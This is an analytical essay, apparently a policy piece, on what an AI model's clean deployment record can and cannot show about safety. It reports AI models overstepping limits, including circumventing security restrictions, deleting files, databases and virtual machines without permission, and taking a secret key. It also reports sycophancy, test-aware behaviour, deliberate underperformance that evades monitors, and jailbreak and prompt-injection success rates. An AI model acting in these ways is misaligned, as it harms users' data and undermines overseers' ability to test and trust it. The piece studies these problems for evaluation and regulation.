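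In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says the model also endorsed harmful and delusional statements.

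The update combined several changes meant to help the model use feedback, memory and recent information better. One change added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to reinforcement learning, which trains the model to give more of the kinds of answer that score highly. These ratings can favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked useful by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

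Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the tests used for release decisions measured it. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares the results with the old one. Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use suggested that people liked the new model. Only some expert testers had doubts. They said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

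OpenAI gave good numbers more weight than a few people's impressions and released the update. The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem clearly from early use and feedback. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

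A larger A/B test would probably have made OpenAI's decision worse. If 55% of users prefer the flattering version, a test with 100 people could easily miss that preference, but a test with a million would establish it and make OpenAI even more confident in releasing the update.

A longer test might have helped. In its first account, OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone who enjoys flattery this week may be tired of it next month, or may have acted on bad advice by then. But a longer test could have helped only if OpenAI had measured these effects, which thumbs-up ratings don't capture.

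The full release exposed the problem within days, probably because users could describe it in their own words and show one another examples. The A/B test had recorded their opinions only as ratings and usage figures. OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its release tests and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good. It also planned an "alpha" stage in which volunteers would try some models early and give direct feedback.

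### Long chats with Bing

In February 2023 Microsoft gave a limited group of people access to a chatbot in its Bing search engine. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first seven days, reports that 71% of ratings for the AI's answers were positive. It also says that in chats of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone Microsoft hadn't intended. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, described more extreme behavior than the post suggests. In a two-hour chat, the chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife.

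Microsoft soon limited people to five turns per chat and 50 a day, where a turn is one question and its answer. It said that about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. At that rate, 100 ordinary chats have a 63% chance of including at least one that long. But people testing a search engine at work seldom talk to it for two hours, and Microsoft acknowledged that internal testing would not typically produce such long chats.

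The preview therefore worked as an early stage should. Microsoft learned about the fault quickly and could restrict the long chats that caused it while leaving the rest of the service running. It later raised the limits to six turns per chat and 60 a day, and planned to raise them further.

### Mental-health emergencies among 800 million users

Some problems affect such a small share of users that they would barely show up in a limited release. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% may be unusually emotionally attached to ChatGPT. These groups overlap.

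ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's chief executive, whom Raicu cites in *About Chatbot Psychosis*. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the first two rates into about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

These figures count people in distress, most of whom might have been in distress without ChatGPT. As with heart attacks in a drug trial, the rate alone cannot show how many cases the product caused or made worse. It is still useful for gauging how many vulnerable people would be affected if an update made the model respond badly to them.

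In a trial with 1,000 users, there would be about an even chance that nobody showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Detecting a change in the rate would take far more people. Suppose an update raised the weekly rate from 0.07% to 0.08%, which would mean 80,000 more people a week among 800 million. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, OpenAI would need about 1.2 million users on each version. That is 0.15% of its users per group, so OpenAI could run the test as a small release, but a new company with 100,000 customers would not have enough users.

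These cases are also hard to count. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 users who showed no signs of psychosis or mania would produce more false alarms than there were real cases. Even clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether a model's responses were desirable.

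OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65% to 80% across these areas. It could measure this partly because it had so much real use to examine. But in its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. Even a large trial at ChatGPT's launch in 2022 would have missed this change.

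### A model that OpenAI's staff tried first

Internal use has caught serious problems before outsiders had access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. When staff used it under monitoring, OpenAI saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed.

Earlier models usually gave up when they hit a security restriction. The new one often kept trying to get past it. In one case it got around the limits on its access to outside systems and published its results on a public site, although its instructions were to post them only inside the company. In another it evaded a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. Earlier models' clean records were therefore weak evidence that the restrictions would hold, because those models hadn't tried as hard to get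 past them.

OpenAI stopped internal use and wrote new tests based on the failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks. It also built a monitor that can pause the work and alert the user. The monitor reviews a whole series of actions, since each step can look harmless by itself. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. By 20 July 2026, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

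OpenAI did not publish how many tasks the model had done before the failures or since, so outsiders can't calculate how much evidence the weeks without failures provide. Internal use can also have effects outside the company. Before OpenAI withdrew the public post, other people had copied the method it contained. The copying did no harm, but a leak of something more dangerous would have been just as hard to undo.

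In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing and disclosing the details. He doubts that monitoring is enough in the longer term if the models keep trying to get around restrictions and become better at it. A few weeks without a detected circumvention don't resolve that doubt, because a more capable model might get around the monitor too.

### GPT-5.6, released after a warning

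OpenAI also found a problem with GPT-5.6 before its general release on 9 July 2026, but didn't hold the model back. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in coding work the strongest version, Sol, was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users had asked for. Simulations predicted an increase in actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without permission. OpenAI found an increase of similar size when it monitored real internal use.

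In one internal case, a user authorised a model to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The model couldn't find them, so it picked three others and ran a destructive clean-up on those without asking. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be lost.

A separate test measured how well models avoid overwriting other people's changes. Sol scored 0.83, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had released earlier models with extra instructions to guard against such overwriting, but it trained GPT-5.6 to be careful without them. It judged serious misbehaviour to be still rare in absolute terms and advised users to supervise the model, particularly on long coding tasks.

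Developers began complaining within days. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an incident record dated 12 July, notes that several had reported serious losses. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes one developer who said the model had cleared the tables of a live database, another who said it had deleted almost all the files on his Mac, and a third who recovered his data from backups.

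OpenAI investigated "a handful of reports" of GPT-5.6 deleting users' files. Willison (2026) quotes its explanation that this most commonly happened when users gave the model full access to their computer and turned off the protections that confined it. The model tried to set up a temporary folder by changing the setting for the location of the user's home folder, then deleted the home folder by mistake. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI said this was extremely rare but should not happen even without the protections, and that it was adding safeguards.

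So internal use had revealed the general tendency, though OpenAI's system card doesn't describe this particular mistake. A longer preview might have found it. If the mistake happened once in 100,000 sessions with full access, by the rule of three it would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300,000 such sessions. To run that many in the 13 days, each of the 20 preview partners would have needed about 1,150 sessions a day. Large companies could run that many, but they may be less likely than a lone developer to turn off the protections.

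OpenAI already knew about the tendency, and more use would not have settled what to do about it. As with GPT-4o, the company had a warning but no published limit that would have stopped the release.

### When staff and customers use different systems

Internal use is a better guide when staff use the same system as customers. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* reports that the company moved all its employees to the setup outside users had while it investigated the quality of its coding tool, Codex. Until then, some internal use had been on a different setup, where a fault in the customers' version might never have appeared.

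Faults can also arise after a model has built up an operating history. On 25 August 2025, a configuration error on some of Anthropic's servers began to corrupt its models' output, occasionally putting Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or causing obvious mistakes in code. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that the error affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Opus 4 had already been available for three months, so no trial before its release, however long, could have caught the error. Trying the new server configuration on a small share of requests might have caught it if somebody had checked for strange characters, which Anthropic now does.

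### Forecasting failures from near misses

Researchers have begun looking for ways to predict rare failures without waiting for them. The rule of three treats all successful trials alike, but some come closer to failure than others. A model asked the same question a thousand times might refuse 999 times and comply once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a particular prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its "elicitation probability". They estimate this probability for each prompt in a small sample, then use the estimates to predict the probability for the riskiest prompt in a much larger sample.

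Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for large n,

log(−log Q(n)) ≈ A − B log n

where A and B are constants. On suitable axes this is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten riskiest prompts in their sample and extend it.

As an invented example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one in 100 million chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The tenfold increase in prompts has halved the number of zeros, from eight to four. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will have a one in 100 chance, and the riskiest in 100,000 will have a one in ten chance. So even if none of the 1,000 prompts produced a dangerous answer when tried once, a developer could learn from them that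 a wider release would probably include a prompt that often does.

Jones and colleagues tested this method on Claude models from 2024, using AI-written prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes in that experiment, 72% were that accurate. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. They also applied the method to multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down.

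The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the sample. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion, which a popular service can receive in a day, would mean extrapolating a thousand times further than that. A factor of ten also matters when the decision depends on whether a failure will happen once a month or three times a week. The forecasts assume that future prompts resemble the sample, but Jones and colleagues point out that real attackers adapt to the model and that people find new uses for it.

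*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) made similar forecasts with 7,725 prompts, which were 309 harmful requests worded 25 ways each. Estimates from 30% of the prompts reliably predicted the chance that the other 70% would include a prompt above a given level of risk. This is a much easier task, because the second group was only a little over twice as large and probably contained other wordings of the same requests.

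### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A developer with a popular model can use its past conversations to test the next one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. Their program takes a random sample of real conversations, with identifying details removed, and cuts each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply, and another model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. This tests the new model on what people actually ask, without showing its answers to any user.

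The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. They compared how well the replays and OpenAI's usual collections of difficult prompts predicted whether types of disallowed content would become more or less common. In the 13 cases where the real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays were correct 12 times (92%) and the difficult prompts seven times (54%).

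Predicting the exact rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the replays were on average no better than assuming every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many rates hardly changed. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated system and the real one, which engineers may be able to fix.

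The method would have revealed calculator hacking before it first reached the public in GPT-5.1. It might also have exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy, if the checking model had classified flattery as a fault.

Replaying old conversations with a new model is much less useful for finding very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Each replay also produces only one reply, so it doesn't show how a user would respond to the new model over the following hour. And if the new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, the old conversations may contain no requests for it.

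Coding agents pose another problem, because a replay that could delete real files might cause the harm it was supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate how files and other tools respond, with access to a copy of the original code. A third model, asked to tell real continuations from simulated ones, picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about as often as by guessing. OpenAI used this kind of simulation to predict the increase in unwanted actions by GPT-5.6.

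Outside researchers can try a weaker version with public data. Using WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted 64% of the time which of two models would do better. Their rate estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent private data.

Developers can also check these forecasts against real use after each release, as long as they keep measuring the same way. OpenAI couldn't fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5 because it had significantly changed its simulation method by the time GPT-5.6 came out. It says it will prioritize such checks in future system cards.

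## What can a clean record not show about an AI model?

Replaying old conversations and extrapolating from risky prompts help with failures that are random and rare. Other failures can be missing from a record of any size, perhaps because nobody has tried to cause them or because they happen where no log would show them. A few are so serious that even one occurrence would be too many. A longer record helps with some of these failures, but with others it only makes people more confident.

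| What a clean record can miss | Would more time help? | Would more varied use help? | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Only if skilled attackers are among the users | Somewhat | Hired attackers, with their hours counted |
| Abilities that new tools bring out | Somewhat | Yes | Repeated tests with the best tools available |
| Slow harm to users | Yes, but it may take years | Little | Following the same people over time |
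| Harm from many agents together | Little, while agents are few | Yes, if the agents meet | Trials of whole groups |
| Different behaviour in tests | Yes, in real use | Yes, in real use | Comparing tests with real use |
| A model that waits for wider powers | Very little | Only if its powers widen | Study of its internals |
| Disasters that must never happen | No | No | Capability tests, safety cases and, for some causes, near misses |

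### Attackers choose where to look

People who want a model to fail try one approach after another until something works, and then they can repeat it and pass it on. A weakness that a million ordinary users never triggered may then produce harmful answers every day.

If one attack in 200 gets past a model's safeguards, someone who makes 500 attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a repeated-attempt test by Gray Swan, a company that probes AI systems for weaknesses. The test used 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an agent reads. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but real attackers can make more than 15 attempts.

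The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for "universal jailbreaks", techniques that override a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says that its testers found one in every system they examined. According to Computer Weekly, the time the testers needed rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, which is still not much time for a serious criminal group.

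Attackers also keep improving after a model's release. In another test, OpenAI had AI models generate prompts designed to get past earlier GPT models. As OpenAI expected, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public was already using, refused these prompts less often than Astra did. A good record from those two models' first weeks could not have covered attacks invented later.

A limited release is particularly poor evidence about misuse, because developers pick early partners who are unlikely to use the model for attacks. The verified organisations that use Claude Mythos, for example, have reputations to lose. A year without misuse among them would show that the model is safe with similar users, and a second year would add little further evidence.

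For misuse, hours of skilled attack would be a better measure of exposure than the number of conversations. If experts spent 300 hours on a model without finding a universal jailbreak, that would be better evidence than ten million requests for recipes. It would still be limited evidence, because by Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has gone 300 hours without failing has about an even chance of going another 300, and the public could easily put in that much effort on the day of release.

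### New tools can make an old model more capable

A model's abilities depend partly on the software around it, which may break a task into steps, check the answers or supply tools. Other people can improve that software long after the developer has finished the model.

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) measured how much difference this can make. The researchers had other AI models write software to help GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, without changing its weights. By itself, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.8% on four sets of test tasks. With the added software, it averaged 76.3% over 57 runs, and every run beat the original score. The best run, with software written by GPT-5.5, reached 91.2%.

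Such gains compound when a project has many steps. If a project required ten of these tasks in a row, and each succeeded independently, the chance of finishing it would rise from about one in 1,300 to 40%. People who had watched the model fail at long projects for months would have had good reason to think it couldn't complete them.

The same thing happens with dangerous skills. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI found that better tools consistently raised models' scores on its cybersecurity tests.

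More time in use helps here, because customers build better software and the developer learns some of what they discover. But the early part of the record then covers a weaker system. A developer could treat powerful new tools as a model update and start a new record, at least for tools it supplies. It has much less control over software that customers write, and none over what people do with downloaded weights. The safer course is to test a model with the best tools anyone can build, assume that better ones will follow, and repeat the tests when they do. Since newer models can write these tools, an old model may need new tests whenever a stronger one comes out.

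### Slow harms look like satisfied customers

A programmer who relies on a model for two years could gradually lose the ability to find bugs without it, even though the log of that period contains thousands of completed tasks and good ratings. Emotional dependence can also look like success in the log, because most usage measures would be high for someone who has stopped seeing friends and talks to a chatbot every evening.

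Developers can test for some of the behaviour that might encourage emotional reliance. OpenAI runs long simulated conversations on the subject and measures the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies. These tests can catch a model that encourages a lonely user to depend on it, but they can't show what happens to real users over a year, because simulated users have no lives outside the conversation.

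More time would reveal slow harms, but the record of a single model version is a poor way to find them. If developers replace their models about every 86 days, as Anthropic did with Opus in 2025, a harm that takes two years to appear would span eight replacements. Researchers would need to follow the same people across versions, periodically test their skills without AI, and compare them with similar people who use it less. Such a study could not finish before a given model's release, so it can only guide later decisions.

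### Agents that work well alone

Some harms arise only when many agents interact. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five leading models in 77 simulated scenarios across four settings. The settings were researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers sharing a queue for merging code before a deadline, patients needing urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups arranging a shared meal or trip. In each scenario, the study compared a single agent serving everyone with a separate agent for each user. Each request was within the models' abilities, so any difference should reflect how well the agents coordinated.

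Separate agents did worse in all four settings, even when they could send one another messages. These are the results for two Claude models:

| Setting and measure | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue: share of the best possible value | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
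| | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

For the shared meals and trips, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did. The separate agents nearly always sent that request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often ordered before reading the request.

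When the number of agents sharing the computing budget grew from four to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. A trial with only four agents would have given little warning of this drop.

An agent may also harm people other than its own user. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, according to an AI judge that the researchers hadn't checked against human judgement. Runs in which this happened usually scored higher. An agent's own user might rate such a run a success, while the damage appeared only in another user's log.

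*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups that performed differently even though the totals of their members' individual choices were almost identical. Each group had nine agents, and each agent had to choose where to send a request. In half of the groups, all nine agents saw the same number in their instructions, and in the other half, each saw a different number. Agents running on OpenAI's Sol model chose option A 160 times out of 216 when the numbers matched and 158 times when they differed. But nine of the 24 groups with different numbers completed all eight available jobs, while none of the groups with matching numbers did.

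The researchers made resources scarce on purpose in these simulations, so the results don't show how often real agents interfere with one another. Paliskara's team also found remedies. With better instructions, the separate Opus 5 agents in the clinic raised their success rate to 95%, above the single agent's. But the remedies differed between settings, and only someone in charge of the setting could apply them. A longer record of agents working alone would not show how they behave together. Developers would have to test agents in groups of realistic size and score the result for everyone affected.

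### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently when it recognises that somebody is testing it. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 test and real transcripts and asked which were which. Given a random transcript of each kind, a model would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the three companies' model families they compared. Because the researchers asked directly, these figures measure what models can recognise, which may be more than they notice unprompted.

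Models also mention being tested without being asked. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found that Astra did so in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Astra behaved well in these tests. In one, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But because Astra recognized testing so often and Apollo had only three days to test it, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment for this reason.

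Evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes adding one line to a test on which Claude models tended to cheat, telling them that the test was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity so that it voiced less suspicion of being tested. In some cases the model then misbehaved more.

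Other studies found little or no effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a comparison of 25 models in which only five changed how often they complied with requests by more than 1% when they thought they were being observed. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing two open models' recognition of tests did not make them favour their own survival more often. But encouraging that recognition in one of them cut the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%, so a test that this model recognised could still make it look better than it was.

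Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs that recognizing a test affects what they do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how investigators read Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In the paper, cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

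Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is, since a model may be careless if it thinks nothing is real. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra attacked systems outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. It often considered that the setting might be simulated, but AISI could not yet tell how much this affected its behavior. In earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described real parts of their surroundings as simulated.

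Models rarely suspect a test during real use, which is one of the best arguments for requiring an operating history. In OpenAI's original internal coding traffic, which came from several models, only 0.76% of the work showed signs that the model suspected a test. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test about as rarely in replayed ChatGPT conversations as in real use. Replays matched real use less closely for coding agents, and Astra voiced suspicion in 9.6% of replayed coding tasks.

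A clean record is least informative in the earliest stages of a release, because a model that works under unusual restrictions, for staff who keep probing it, may have good reason to suspect a test.

### A model that waits

A model with aims that its developer didn't intend might behave well until it had enough access to pursue them. A limited release wouldn't give it that access, and recognising this would be enough for it to keep behaving well, even if it couldn't recognise tests.

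Suppose an assessor gives a 90% chance that a model is sound, 9% that it is careless, and 1% that it is waiting for a chance to misbehave. A long clean record rules out carelessness, but the chance that the model is waiting rises slightly, to 1.1%, because a sound model and a waiting one produce the same record. A longer record would not expose a model that waited without slipping.

The 1% figure is invented, and none of the measurements above found a model waiting like this in ordinary use. Waiting perfectly would also be hard, because every copy would have to keep to the plan through millions of separate conversations. A very large record might therefore contain a slip, though someone would have to recognise it as one. So a long record has some value even here, but only if the model makes mistakes.

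Widening the model's powers in small steps would help more. Each step would test whether the model behaves well with that much access, though not with the next increase. Developers can also read the reasoning that models write before they act, but this is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was less likely than its predecessors' to reveal misbehaviour, and warned that further declines would soon significantly reduce its confidence in detecting many kinds of it.

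### Near misses

Some events must not happen even once, such as an attack with an engineered virus that kills millions of people. A model's record on such events stays clean until the first one happens, whether the risk is high or low.

Other industries learn from near misses, which are events that almost became disasters. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules require near misses to be investigated without blame, and banking rules use them in managing risk. Near misses are more common than disasters, so there are enough of them to count. They might have exposed the Therac-25's bug and the 737 MAX's faulty software before anyone died.

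Two AI models can have equally clean records for the most serious misbehaviour and still differ in less serious misbehaviour, as OpenAI's replays of 54,218 internal coding tasks show. A monitor graded misbehaviour from 0 to 4, with level 3 for acts a reasonable user would strongly object to and level 4 for acts that are part of a broader misaligned plan. Neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol reached level 4, so the rule of three gives both the same 95% upper bound on the rate of such acts, about one in 18,000 tasks. But Astra had 34 flags at level 3 and Sol had 73, and chance alone would very rarely produce so large a difference. In one of Astra's cases, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages.

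Near misses are useful evidence about disasters if both have the same cause. OpenAI attributes most of the misbehaviour to eagerness to finish the task and to reading instructions too permissively. An agent that takes a key without asking could do serious damage in the same way in other circumstances, so these flags are good evidence about that kind of accident. They reveal little about whether a model is waiting for a chance to do serious harm, because such a model would avoid near misses as carefully as disasters until then.

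The count also depends on what the monitor can detect. OpenAI's monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and Astra's reveals less, so some of the drop from 73 to 34 may be due to worse detection.

Estimating how often disasters will happen from near misses is even harder, because nobody has the data to tell how often a near miss becomes a disaster. Astra had about one level-3 flag per 1,600 tasks. If one in 1,000 such events became a disaster, there would be one disaster per 1.6 million tasks, but if one in a million did, there would be one per 1.6 billion.

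Data are more limited outside the companies. *Designing escalation criteria* cites the OECD's finding that definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) asks developers whether they have procedures for identifying, tracking and sharing near misses, but it is only guidance. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that incident databases can't be used to measure risk, even with more reports, unless we also know how much people use the systems and what share of incidents gets reported. They chose driverless cars for their detailed example because companies must report incidents, which can then be compared with the distance driven. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that collecting reports isn't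 enough to learn from incidents, since somebody also has to work out the causes.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on a record

Most of the evidence about whether a model could contribute to the worst disasters has to come from outside its operating history. A capability test can be enough if the model clearly lacks the ability. For example, if experts with the best available tools can't get useful help with a weapon from a model, its operating history with weapons requests hardly matters.

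The argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities stops working as models improve. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. From then on, the case for its safety had to rest on what the model is inclined to do and on what would stop it. Capability tests are also reliable only if the model is trying to do well. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to, could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing.

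Researchers can study a model's internals instead of relying on its statements or behavior. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that all six open models it examined distinguished internally between tests and real use. Researchers can look for such signals even when the model's output doesn't mention them. Outsiders usually can't do this with the strongest models because they don't have the weights. Finding a signal is also easier than showing that a dangerous one is absent.

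A safety case can combine these kinds of evidence. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic's assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model, considers how people use the model, the company's experience with earlier models, checks on training, and tests of relevant abilities such as keeping secrets. Operating history is one part of the argument, and the other parts cover what it can't show. Li and colleagues would add a measure of how easily the model recognises each test, because a safety case that relies on recognisable tests must allow for the model behaving differently in real use.

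Reports of incidents weaken an argument based on a clean record much more than a period without incidents strengthens it. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low" instead of "very low" because of recent disclosures about incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A few months without an incident could not have justified lowering the rating by the same amount.

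## What would an operating history rule for AI have to specify, and what would it cost?

An operating history rule is most useful against failures that happen often enough to be counted and that somebody will recognise. Many mistakes an AI agent makes in ordinary work are of this kind. Suppose a developer wants to release a model for office tasks such as answering email, updating spreadsheets and paying invoices. The rule below is invented, but a regulator writing a real one would have to make each of the same choices.

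### How many users, and for how long?

The rule is meant to limit actions that cost somebody at least $1 million and can't be undone, such as destroying a company's customer database or paying a large invoice to a fraudster. The regulator wants 95% confidence that such an action occurs in fewer than one in 10 million tasks. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 30 million tasks without one.

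This standard is demanding for a single worker. A clerk who does 50 tasks a day for 220 days a year would need about 900 years to complete 10 million. But it allows a lot of harm from a popular product. If 10 million people each gave the model 50 tasks a day, a model exactly at the limit would cause about 50 such harms a day.

The developer can collect the 30 million tasks slowly from a few users or quickly from many. The table assumes 50 tasks per user per day. Its last column assumes a model that causes one harm per million tasks, ten times the limit. That column also assumes that people need three days to notice the first harm and switch the model off, about as long as OpenAI took to recognise the problem with GPT-4o.

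| Users | Tasks a day | Time to reach 30 million tasks | Average harms before the bad model is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100,000 | 300 days | 1.3 |
| 20,000 | 1 million | 30 days | 4 |
| 100,000 | 5 million | 6 days | 16 |
| 1 million | 50 million | 14 hours | 151 |

The bad model would cause about 30 harms in 30 million tasks however many people used it, but somebody can stop a small trial after the first harm. With a million users, the developer would reach 30 million tasks and pass before anyone noticed any harm.

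The rule should therefore count a task as clean only after, say, two weeks without a report of harm. It could also let the trial grow in stages. In 30 days, 2,000 users would complete 3 million tasks. If none caused a harm, the rate would probably be below one in a million, so 20,000 users could expect at most about one harm a day. They would complete the other 27 million tasks in 27 days. With a two-week wait after each stage, the trial would take 85 days, compared with 314 for 2,000 users alone. That is still about as long as the Opus models that Anthropic released in 2025 stayed its newest, which was about 86 days on average.

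A trial that allows no harm also rejects many good models. A model that causes one harm in 50 million tasks has a harm rate a fifth of the limit, but it would still fail a 30-million-task trial 45% of the time. Allowing up to three harms in about 78 million tasks would give the same confidence, and this model would pass 93% of the time. The regulator would have to choose the allowance before the trial. Otherwise, if a developer could respond to one harm by extending the trial to 47 million tasks, a model exactly at the limit would have nearly an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%.

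Allowing three harms means accepting three losses of $1 million or more, possibly borne by people who never agreed to the trial. The developer should at least have to carry insurance, as companies that test driverless cars in California do.

### What counts, and what stops the trial?

The rule has to define what counts as a task, or the developer could split each job into ten and reach the required number in a tenth of the time. It also has to control the mix of tasks. If only 1% of the tasks involved paying an invoice, 30 million tasks would include 300,000 payments, enough to rule out only payment failures more common than one in 100,000. A regulator worried about payments would need to set a separate minimum for them. Ordinary inboxes may contain few deliberate attacks, so the regulator would also want a separate test by hired attackers.

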